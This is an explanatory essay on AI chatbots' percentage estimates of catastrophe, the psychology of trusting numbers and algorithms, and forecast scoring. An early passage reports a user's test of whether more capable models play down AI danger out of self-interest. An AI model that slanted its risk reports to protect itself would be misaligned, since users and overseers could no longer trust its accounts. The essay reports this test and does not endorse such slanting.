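# AI systems' numerical estimates of catastrophe: why people believe them and how to check them

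## What does it mean when an AI system gives the odds of a catastrophe?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude how likely a nuclear war is this decade, or how likely AI is to end humanity, and the reply often contains a percentage. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Some researchers and companies also build AI systems solely for forecasting, and the best of these do well on ordinary questions about politics and the economy. A percentage from a chatbot looks the same as one from a forecasting system. To interpret either one and decide whether to believe it, a reader needs to know how the system produced it and how accurate that system's earlier estimates were.

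On March 18, 2024, a user of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated the dangers of AI, posted a conversation under the title *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The user had asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for its best guess at the chance that a future artificial superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything) would harm humanity, assuming no radical change in society's priorities. The reply gave an estimate of "perhaps around 30-50%", with a caveat that this was rough and intuitive. It listed five considerations, including the difficulty of giving a machine human values and the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and protect itself.

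Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the figure can't be used to predict what a current one would write. The post is still worth reading for the user's reasons for taking the number seriously. The user argued that language models can solve "previously-unseen logic problems", have a "capacity for holding world models" (internal representations of how things work, as opposed to memorized sentences), and make other probability estimates "that are usually reasonable". The user concluded that the figure rested on "something more than simply being a stochastic parrot", the dismissive name for a program that recombines phrases without understanding them, but added that this was only an opinion.

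Skill at logic problems would show that a program can reason, but not that it reached this particular number by reasoning. The remark that its other estimates are "usually reasonable" is more relevant because it concerns past performance at the same task, but it is only an impression, and the post contains no scores. Two further details count against the user's interpretation. The reply presented its estimate as based on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and of others in the same field, which is roughly what we would expect if the program were repeating their views. When the user asked the same question in a new session, the program gave no number, even after repeated requests.

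The user had set out to test whether more capable models play down the danger, which might be a sign of self-interest. The opposite seemed to happen. GPT-4 acknowledged the risk more than ChatGPT 3.5 did, and Claude Sonnet took it seriously. But a few conversations with three models from two companies are not enough to separate the effect of capability from that of how each company trained its models to talk about AI.

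The question, the reply and the post's title also described three different events, none with a date. The question was about a superintelligence that would "harm humanity", which could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction. The reply gave the odds that superintelligence "could pose an existential risk and cause severe harm", but a 40% chance that something could pose a risk doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of the disaster. The title gave the odds of existential risk.

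### What people mean by "doom"

Human estimates have the same defect. They received wide news coverage in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, noted that Hubinger considered current risks low; his figure was about future systems. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*,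 and the general public learned the insiders' term p(doom), which means a person's probability that AI causes extinction or some comparable disaster.

Reporters soon began comparing prominent people's estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, would not give a percentage but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the lowest estimate, putting the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

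The estimates, from Huang's at one end to Yampolskiy's at the other, don't form a single scale, because these people were not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger estimated the chance that all humans die within ten years. His colleague Samuel Marks, in the same exchange, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", but the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* described it as a 25% chance of threats to jobs and security. Other people count the collapse of civilization, or humanity's loss of control over its own society, as doom.

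A broad event is always at least as probable as any narrower event inside it. Someone can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of extinction, collapse or loss of control at 25%, so Hubinger and Amodei may not disagree. The time span matters as much as the breadth of the event. A constant risk of 10% per decade comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years. A 20% chance spread evenly over thirty years is about 7% per decade, so a person who says "20% in the coming decades" could be less worried about the next ten years than Hubinger is.

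Even one person's estimate can be reported as the chance of different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, has for some time given a figure of 10% to 20%. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* covers a 2025 interview in which this was the chance that AI systems "take over". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a public discussion, reports his estimate as 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) applies the 10% to 20% to societal collapse, while *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable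 estimate". Reporters are surely responsible for some of these differences. But a takeover need not kill anyone, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which event it refers to.

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios quotes. A month later, Huang complained that the 10% is "not grounded on science". The two men nearly agree about the evidence for such figures, but they disagree about what follows. Huang wants an end to predictions. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

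Dina distinguishes between calling a prediction ungrounded, which is a claim about the evidence, and putting its probability at 0%. Huang has done both. But a lack of scientific support for 10% doesn't show that the probability is zero. Zero is also a numerical estimate, and justifying it would take very strong evidence, even for a date as near as 2030.

### What a probability can be

Hinton's bus example is persuasive partly because buses have a track record. A transport authority can count the journeys on a route and the crashes among them. A probability of this kind is a long-run frequency, the share of many similar cases in which the event occurs. Forecasters call the share observed in the past the base rate. Nobody can calculate one for the arrival of superintelligence, because there are no past cases to count. An analyst may instead count outcomes in a set of past events thought to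 resemble it, such as earlier dangerous technologies, but the choice of set is a judgment, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

For a one-off event, two other meanings remain. One is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a disaster thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn with nine white ones. Credences should be coherent, which means they obey the rules of probability, so someone who gives a disaster 10% should give its absence 90%. This is a weak requirement, since Yampolskiy at 99.99% and a skeptic at 0.01% can both meet it. You also can't tell from the number how much thought or evidence is behind it. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

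The other meaning is the output of a model, that is, a set of explicit assumptions from which a probability follows. Suppose a disaster has the same chance *h* of occurring in every year, and the years are independent. The chance of at least one such disaster in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 1% and *n* is ten, the chance is 9.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but readers can dispute the 1% or the assumption that it stays fixed. The main advantage of the model is that it makes both explicit.

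The word "model" can mislead here, because a language model is a model of text. When a chatbot's reply contains "30-50%", the program wrote that figure, piece by piece, as a likely continuation of the conversation. The figure doesn't come from a model of superintelligence or nuclear war with a term for each thing that could go wrong. It is a credence only if the program has something like beliefs, and people who study these systems disagree about whether it does. We can still treat the stated probability (the one written out in the answer) as if it were a credence, collect many of them, and compare them with what happens.

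### Keeping score

Statisticians check a set of forecasts for calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Forecasts discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Both properties can be measured only on questions whose outcomes are now known.

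The most common single measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

*N* is the number of questions, *f* is the forecast for each one, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

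Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to publish what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* but the published forecast is *f*. The forecaster should then expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *f*, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score.

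Calibration alone is a low bar. Take 100 questions, on ten of which the event occurs, and three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | perfect | none | 0.090 |
| 40% on twenty questions, of which eight come true; 2.5% on the other eighty, of which two come true | perfect | good | 0.068 |
| 60% on the ten that come true; 50% on the other ninety | poor | perfect | 0.241 |

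A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to anyone who wants to know which of a hundred possible events to prepare for. Another forecaster might have perfect discrimination, giving every event that happens higher odds than any that doesn't, and still score badly because none of the events given a 50% chance happen, when about half should. Someone who took those percentages at face value would prepare for many disasters that never come.

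Checking forecasts this way takes many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If humanity still exists in September 2036, a 10% forecast of its extinction by then will score 0.01 and a 1% forecast will score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, although one forecast is ten times the other. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Estimates without a deadline, like most of those in circulation in September 2026, are even harder to check, because there is no date by which they can be shown to be wrong.

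### Computed, reliable, both or neither

Someone who meets an AI system's estimate of catastrophe should therefore ask whether a calculation produced the number and, separately, whether the number is reliable. A calculation doesn't guarantee reliability, though people tend to assume it does. A spreadsheet may multiply six probabilities and give the result to three decimal places, but if the six probabilities were guesses, the result is no more reliable than they are. An estimate can also be reliable without a calculation. An experienced doctor may judge patients' chances of recovery by instinct and, over hundreds of patients, turn out to be well calibrated.

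The answers depend a good deal on the kind of source, and "AI" covers several. A chatbot answer is a general-purpose language model's reply in ordinary conversation, with no forecasting procedure built around it. The LessWrong figure came from a chatbot. The reply included reasons but no calculation, and the user had no record of the model's earlier forecasts to check it against. A forecasting system combines a language model with a search for current information, several rounds of estimation, and a rule for merging the results into one forecast. The merging is a real calculation, but its inputs are probabilities that a language model wrote down. Some forecasting systems now have a track record, meaning scores on many resolved questions for which they fixed their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. A statistical model consists of stated assumptions and data, like the constant yearly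 risk above. Its number is computed in the full sense, because another person can repeat every step, but it can still be badly wrong.

The boundaries are not always sharp, because a chatbot with the right tools can write a small statistical model, run it, and report the result. The estimate then depends on the program's assumptions, so those need checking, rather than the fluency of the text. An easier mistake to make is treating a forecasting system's good record as evidence that the language model inside it forecasts well. That record reflects the whole procedure, including the search for information and the combining of many estimates. Someone who asks the same language model the same question in an ordinary chat window would need separate evidence that such answers are accurate.

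## Does a percentage persuade more than a word?

Most people who read a chatbot's estimate of a catastrophe have no record of its earlier forecasts, so they judge the estimate partly by how it is expressed. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, usually with human advisers and topics such as sports scores or share prices. People generally find a percentage more informative than a word, and they tend to take a very exact figure as a sign of knowledge. But in experiments that directly compared forecasters who used numbers with those who used words, people found neither group more credible overall.

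### Precision as a sign of knowledge

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on exact and rounded numbers in 2014. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. They judged people more confident when their answers had more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the second, a game modeled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, 163 paid players guessed the prices of items using suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested figures like $63 to those who had suggested figures like $60, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Neither account gives the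 size of the preference.

With most speakers, it is sensible to take a precise number as a sign of good evidence. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a cooperative conversation try to be truthful and to give as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to numbers in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. Speakers round when the exact value doesn't matter or when they don't know it, and listeners treat round numbers, including multiples of five, as approximate. Someone who writes "17.4%" could have written "about 20%", which is easier to say and defend. A listener who assumes there was a reason for the extra digits will conclude that the speaker has evidence good enough to tell 17.4% from 17%. Such evidence usually takes work to gather, so the listener also credits the speaker with expertise.

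Evidence from human estimates partly supports this. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not.

Listeners also want precision for its own sake. A forecast that the chance of nuclear war this century is between 0% and 100% is certain to be right but useless. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. The rankings fitted a model in which an estimate's appeal is the sum of a term for accuracy and a term for informativeness. A gain in one can therefore make up for a loss in the other, so people may prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it.

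Precision doesn't indicate knowledge when a speaker can be precise without effort or risk. A language model can write "17.4%" as easily as "about 20%", with no extra evidence for the decimal. People can bluff this way too, but they risk their reputation with anyone who remembers the figure.

Almost no forecaster could justify the decimal in 17.4% from a track record. Distinguishing a true frequency of 17.4% from one of 17% would take about 0.17 × 0.83 × (2/0.004)², or roughly 35,000, resolved questions, all with forecasts at that level. This calculation sets the gap equal to two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical sampling error in an observed frequency.

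A round figure may come from a more precise estimate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Confidence confusion* considers a forecaster whose best estimate is 31.5%, give or take 2.5 points. Writing 31.5% may mislead readers about the forecaster's confidence, but rounding to 30% misleads them about the best estimate. For a technical audience, the commenter suggests stating the margin as well.

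### The prestige of mathematics

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that researchers in the new field were too much in awe of mathematics. To test this, Eriksson asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100 (*The nonsense math effect*, 2012). One abstract was about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. One of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" that included an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

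Participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. That is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), and it depended heavily on the reader's background:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
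| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Experience of reading research didn't help, as participants who had read more than 100 reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson points out that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields. This is also only one experiment on one nonsensical equation, and a percentage is much easier to understand. Nearly everyone knows what 10% means, though a chatbot's reader usually can't see where the figure came from.

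The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification when outsiders don't trust their personal judgment. A figure produced by fixed rules seems to leave the official no room for favoritism, and a decision based on it can look as though nobody made it. One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways under pressure from rival agencies and other opponents. British actuaries in the nineteenth century, whose professional standing was more secure, resisted demands to reduce their work to precise rules and insisted that it needed expert judgment. On Porter's account, heavy use of numbers can be a sign of weak authority as much as of good knowledge.

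Part of Porter's argument fits chatbots well. A percentage on a screen looks impersonal because it comes with no visible career or political loyalty, and a reader may suppose that no one's opinion went into it (whether people trust machines more than other sources is a separate matter). His point about rules fits poorly. The Corps' opponents could study its method and dispute the figures, and a second engineer who applied the same method should have arrived at a similar answer. The LessWrong user who got "30-50%" from Claude had no method to examine, and a new session produced no number at all. A statistical model with published assumptions is much closer to what Porter described.

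### Numbers against words

People tend to prefer hearing probabilities as numbers but expressing them in words. Erev and Cohen reported this mismatch in 1990, and several other teams have found that listeners prefer numbers. Ulmer and colleagues note that the mismatch depends on the setting. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences, speakers often choose numbers too.

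People sometimes choose words over numbers for selfish reasons. In an experiment reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), 500 "senders" knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to 500 "receivers", who had to guess it. Senders chose words over numbers 14% of the time when they earned more for accurate guesses, and 25 percentage points more often when they earned more for guesses that were too high or too low. The increase was 29 points in a second experiment, in which 145 academic researchers described the results of published studies to government policymakers.

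Thaler and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, saying "66%" is a lie, but saying "probable" is defensible and may persuade just as well. Yet in the first experiment, 72% of receivers who saw a number called the message "very informative", compared with 17% of those who saw words.

People can find a message informative without finding its author credible. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied how people judge forecasters whose predictions turn out badly. When an unlikely event happened, participants thought better of a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance than of one who had called it "unlikely". Before participants learned the outcome, the format made no significant difference to their opinion of the forecaster.

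*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, on whether numbers help in general. Each participant read about a financial adviser who either called a stock "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially or gave a low or high percentage chance that it would. The participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser.

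Numbers had no overall advantage over words. When the adviser had given a low probability and the stock rose, the number did better than the word, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. This independently replicated the earlier result. When the stock fell after a low-probability forecast, the word did better, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. Format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

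Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" and "a 20% chance" draw attention to different outcomes, even though they express about the same probability. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so an investor hears it as advice against buying. The adviser then gets more credit if that advice works out and more blame if it doesn't. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the event happening. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both draw attention to the event happening.

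This matters for catastrophes because most estimates of them are well below 50%. "A 10% chance of extinction" makes readers think about extinction, while "extinction is unlikely" makes them think about survival. A writer can therefore make the same belief sound alarming or reassuring without changing the probability much. Readers can only judge the credibility of an extinction forecast before the outcome, and Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility at that stage.

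Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making* covers research on "quantification fixation", the influence numbers have when people compare options. If this also applies to risks, a disaster with a percentage attached could get more attention than an equally serious one that experts have described only in words.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

People don't necessarily dislike advice that expresses uncertainty, which is some evidence that exact figures don't persuade mainly by suggesting confidence. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advice that contained a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. The one exception,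 according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people follow such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* reports 12 more studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction, for example 45. Some also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Those who saw the interval were about 3 percentage points more likely to use the model's prediction instead of their own. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though not always statistically significant.

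A range can make advice slightly more persuasive, even when the advice is bad. In one of their studies, Gaertig and Simmons added a large random error to the predictions they gave some participants, and they found no sign that the range's effect depended on the quality of the advice.

Trust in official statistics similarly falls only slightly when their uncertainty is given as a numerical range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments and a field experiment, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four online experiments, the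 range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the statistic.

One of the four was a replication with a national sample, for which the researchers published their predictions and analysis plan in advance. It used politically contentious migration figures, and people's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. In the field experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a live article about unemployment, and adding a range did not measurably reduce their trust.

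These are among the better-replicated findings on numerical form, although much of the replication comes from the original teams. They don't transfer perfectly to a chatbot's "30-50%". The range around the unemployment figure came from a survey with a known margin of error, and the range around the football score came from past games. Gaertig and Simmons could count how often real scores fell inside their intervals, but nobody can do that for a range around the probability of a single disaster. The caveat that Claude's estimate was rough and intuitive was accurate, and its range is not a measured margin of error.

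### What chatbots and people mean by "likely"

The best argument for using numbers is that words hide disagreement. If one analyst thinks a disaster has a 5% chance and another thinks 30%, both may call it "unlikely" and believe they agree. When participants in Collins and Mandel's second experiment translated "unlikely" into a percentage, their answers had a standard deviation of 27 points. Their average was 48%, far above the roughly 20% found in earlier reviews, so some may have misread the question. "Possible" is even vaguer. Studies of how people use and interpret it have produced values from 17% to 89%, according to Ulmer and colleagues.

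The meaning of these words also depends on the subject. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave "possible" a higher probability when it described a risk of deafness than when it described an equally common risk of insomnia. Other experiments found that people assign lower probabilities to the same words when the event is rare. Human extinction would be both extremely severe and unprecedented. Its severity would raise the probability a reader assigns to "possible" and its rarity would lower it, so the reader's interpretation is hard to guess.

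Readers can also misunderstand the words chatbots use for probability. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, compared the percentages that people and language models attach to words like "maybe" and "probably". The percentages were similar for extremes such as "impossible" but differed for the words in between. In Kejriwal's example, a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' percentages also shifted when the researchers changed "he" to "she" in a prompt, or wrote it in Chinese instead of English.

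A larger comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), found a smaller gap between models and people. The researchers asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, the models' numbers were higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

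The average human values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' values add up to about 96, a combined gap of 11 points. If the two words share that gap equally, the gap for "likely" is 5 or 6 points, well below Kejriwal's 15. The studies may have used different models, and human averages also vary. Participants in Collins and Mandel's experiment put "likely" at 63%, compared with about 70% in the reviews those researchers consulted.

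Both studies nevertheless found differences in the same direction, one that could lead readers to underestimate the risk of a disaster. If a chatbot calls a nuclear war "unlikely", readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the chatbot would give if asked for a number. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift in their numbers.

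Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5, the best of the 19, missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. A program that answered 50 every time would have missed by 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may be more consistent. But even a model that translates consistently between words and numbers can write "unlikely" in an answer without having estimated a probability.

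Readers also cannot count on a chatbot to hedge when it should. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found that the models' use of confident and cautious phrases varied greatly with the subject and the conversation. These phrases were an excellent guide to which answers were correct for some models, but others used confident wording more often when they were wrong.

A stated probability at least removes the ambiguity of a word like "unlikely". When senders in Thaler and colleagues' experiment wanted to be understood, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points after a number and 8.7 points after words. When senders wanted to mislead, the errors were 12.9 and 26.1 points. Senders were more honest with numbers partly because most were unwilling to state a false one, and we can't assume that a language model has the same reluctance. A number can still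 be wrong, but other people can compare it with their own estimates and, if the event has a deadline, score it. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts use numerical probabilities for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice, so that listeners don't have to guess whether "unlikely" was meant as a forecast or as advice.

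## Do people trust a number more because a machine produced it?

Most of the advisers in the research on numbers and words were human. Other experiments give participants the same advice but tell some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants give the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm. But people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Nobody will watch a forecast of human extinction fail, so readers may keep their initial trust in the machine that produced it.

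### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move toward advice when it is attributed to other people or to an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that 163 was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from their guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

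The researchers used a standard measure of advice-taking:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 153 after reading the advice has a weight on advice of 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The algorithm's label raised the average in every task:

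| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a man's weight (student sample) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Another 52 students could choose their adviser, and 39 of them picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers who study judgment to predict the result of the romantic attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

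The label also affected confidence. In the first experiment, participants estimated the chance that their own guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. The average estimate rose from 71% to 80% after advice from an algorithm, but only to 75% after advice from people.

These experiments show that human opinions become more persuasive when people read that an algorithm has processed them. That could easily happen with a chatbot. The Claude reply on LessWrong, for example, presented its 30–50% as based on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in the field. But the results don't show that people accept a machine's numbers uncritically. Someone who receives a single stranger's guess should usually move their own estimate about halfway toward it, and further toward an average of hundreds of guesses. Even the participants who thought the average came from an algorithm moved no more than halfway,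 so on the whole they trusted it too little.

What participants understood by "algorithm" also matters. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word. The most common kind of answer, at 42%, was mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Many participants probably took the label to mean that someone had worked the number out. Readers will trust a chatbot's percentage for the same reason only if they think of chatbots in that way, and that trust may be misplaced.

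### After people see a mistake

Four years earlier, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had reported what looks like the opposite result. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted the percentile that real business students had reached in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, different groups of participants saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 students, how well they themselves did, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

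In the paid round, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

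Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. They also found it in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made errors about twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model and the human forecast saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Among people who had seen the model do better, the drop in betting on it was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test this.

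The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that most people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the algorithm. Dietvorst's 2015 paper tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, though later writers often cite it as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no errors, and found that participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker over their own estimates than over a stranger's. People tend to overrate their own judgment whatever they compare it with.

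Confidence may fall so sharply because people expect too much of a machine to begin with, or because they doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions both explanations. But bad advice does not always leave people less willing to follow a machine than a human. In an investment experiment in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people initially followed a human adviser and an algorithm about equally, at 56% and 58%. The algorithm gained a lead of about 16 points over the first week. After bad advice on day 7, both returned to roughly where they had started.

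### Forecasts that never visibly fail

Dietvorst's participants saw each predicted percentile next to the true one, so they could tell how large each error was. Someone who reads that the chance of nuclear war by 2036 is 10% will never get such feedback, because a single outcome can't show how far off the probability was.

A reader of catastrophe estimates is therefore in much the same position as Dietvorst's control group, which had seen no errors and mostly favored the algorithm. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), one team of researchers argues that the preference for algorithms declines as the adviser's past performance becomes easier to see, but a chatbot has no past performance in estimating extinction for readers to examine.

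Other findings suggest that people might be more skeptical of machines' estimates about catastrophes than about songs or body weight. People are more reluctant to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks and high-risk decisions, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), and estimating the odds of extinction involves a lot of subjective judgment and very high stakes. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti reported in 2020 that people are less willing to use even the best available algorithm when the outcome is hard to predict. People seem to prefer a method that might occasionally be almost perfect, and they think human judgment offers that chance.

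Expertise has a similar effect. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which summarizes a presentation of Logg's research, reports that 70 national security experts relied less on an algorithm's advice than 301 lay people did. The experts discounted all advice heavily, which made them less accurate. A specialist in nuclear strategy may therefore dismiss, with or without good reason, a chatbot's figure that impresses a newspaper reader.

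None of these experiments asked people about extinction, so how the effects balance out in that case is a matter of judgment. The machine label probably has the most influence on readers who have no estimate of their own. Many people have never tried to estimate the probability of human extinction, and they are more likely than specialists to treat the first number they see as a starting point.

### Why people defer to machines

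The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people use a mental shortcut, the "machine heuristic", in which they assume that whatever a machine produces is accurate and impartial, without examining it. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, people who strongly held this belief about machines were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine travel agent than to a human one.

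The shortcut of treating a machine's number as impartial often works, because calculators and weather models have no opinions that could bias their results. It works less well for language models, which learn from human writing, including arguments by people with strong views on the danger of AI. Developers also train these models in how to discuss that danger. A chatbot's percentage can therefore reflect human opinions that readers would recognize more easily in a newspaper column.

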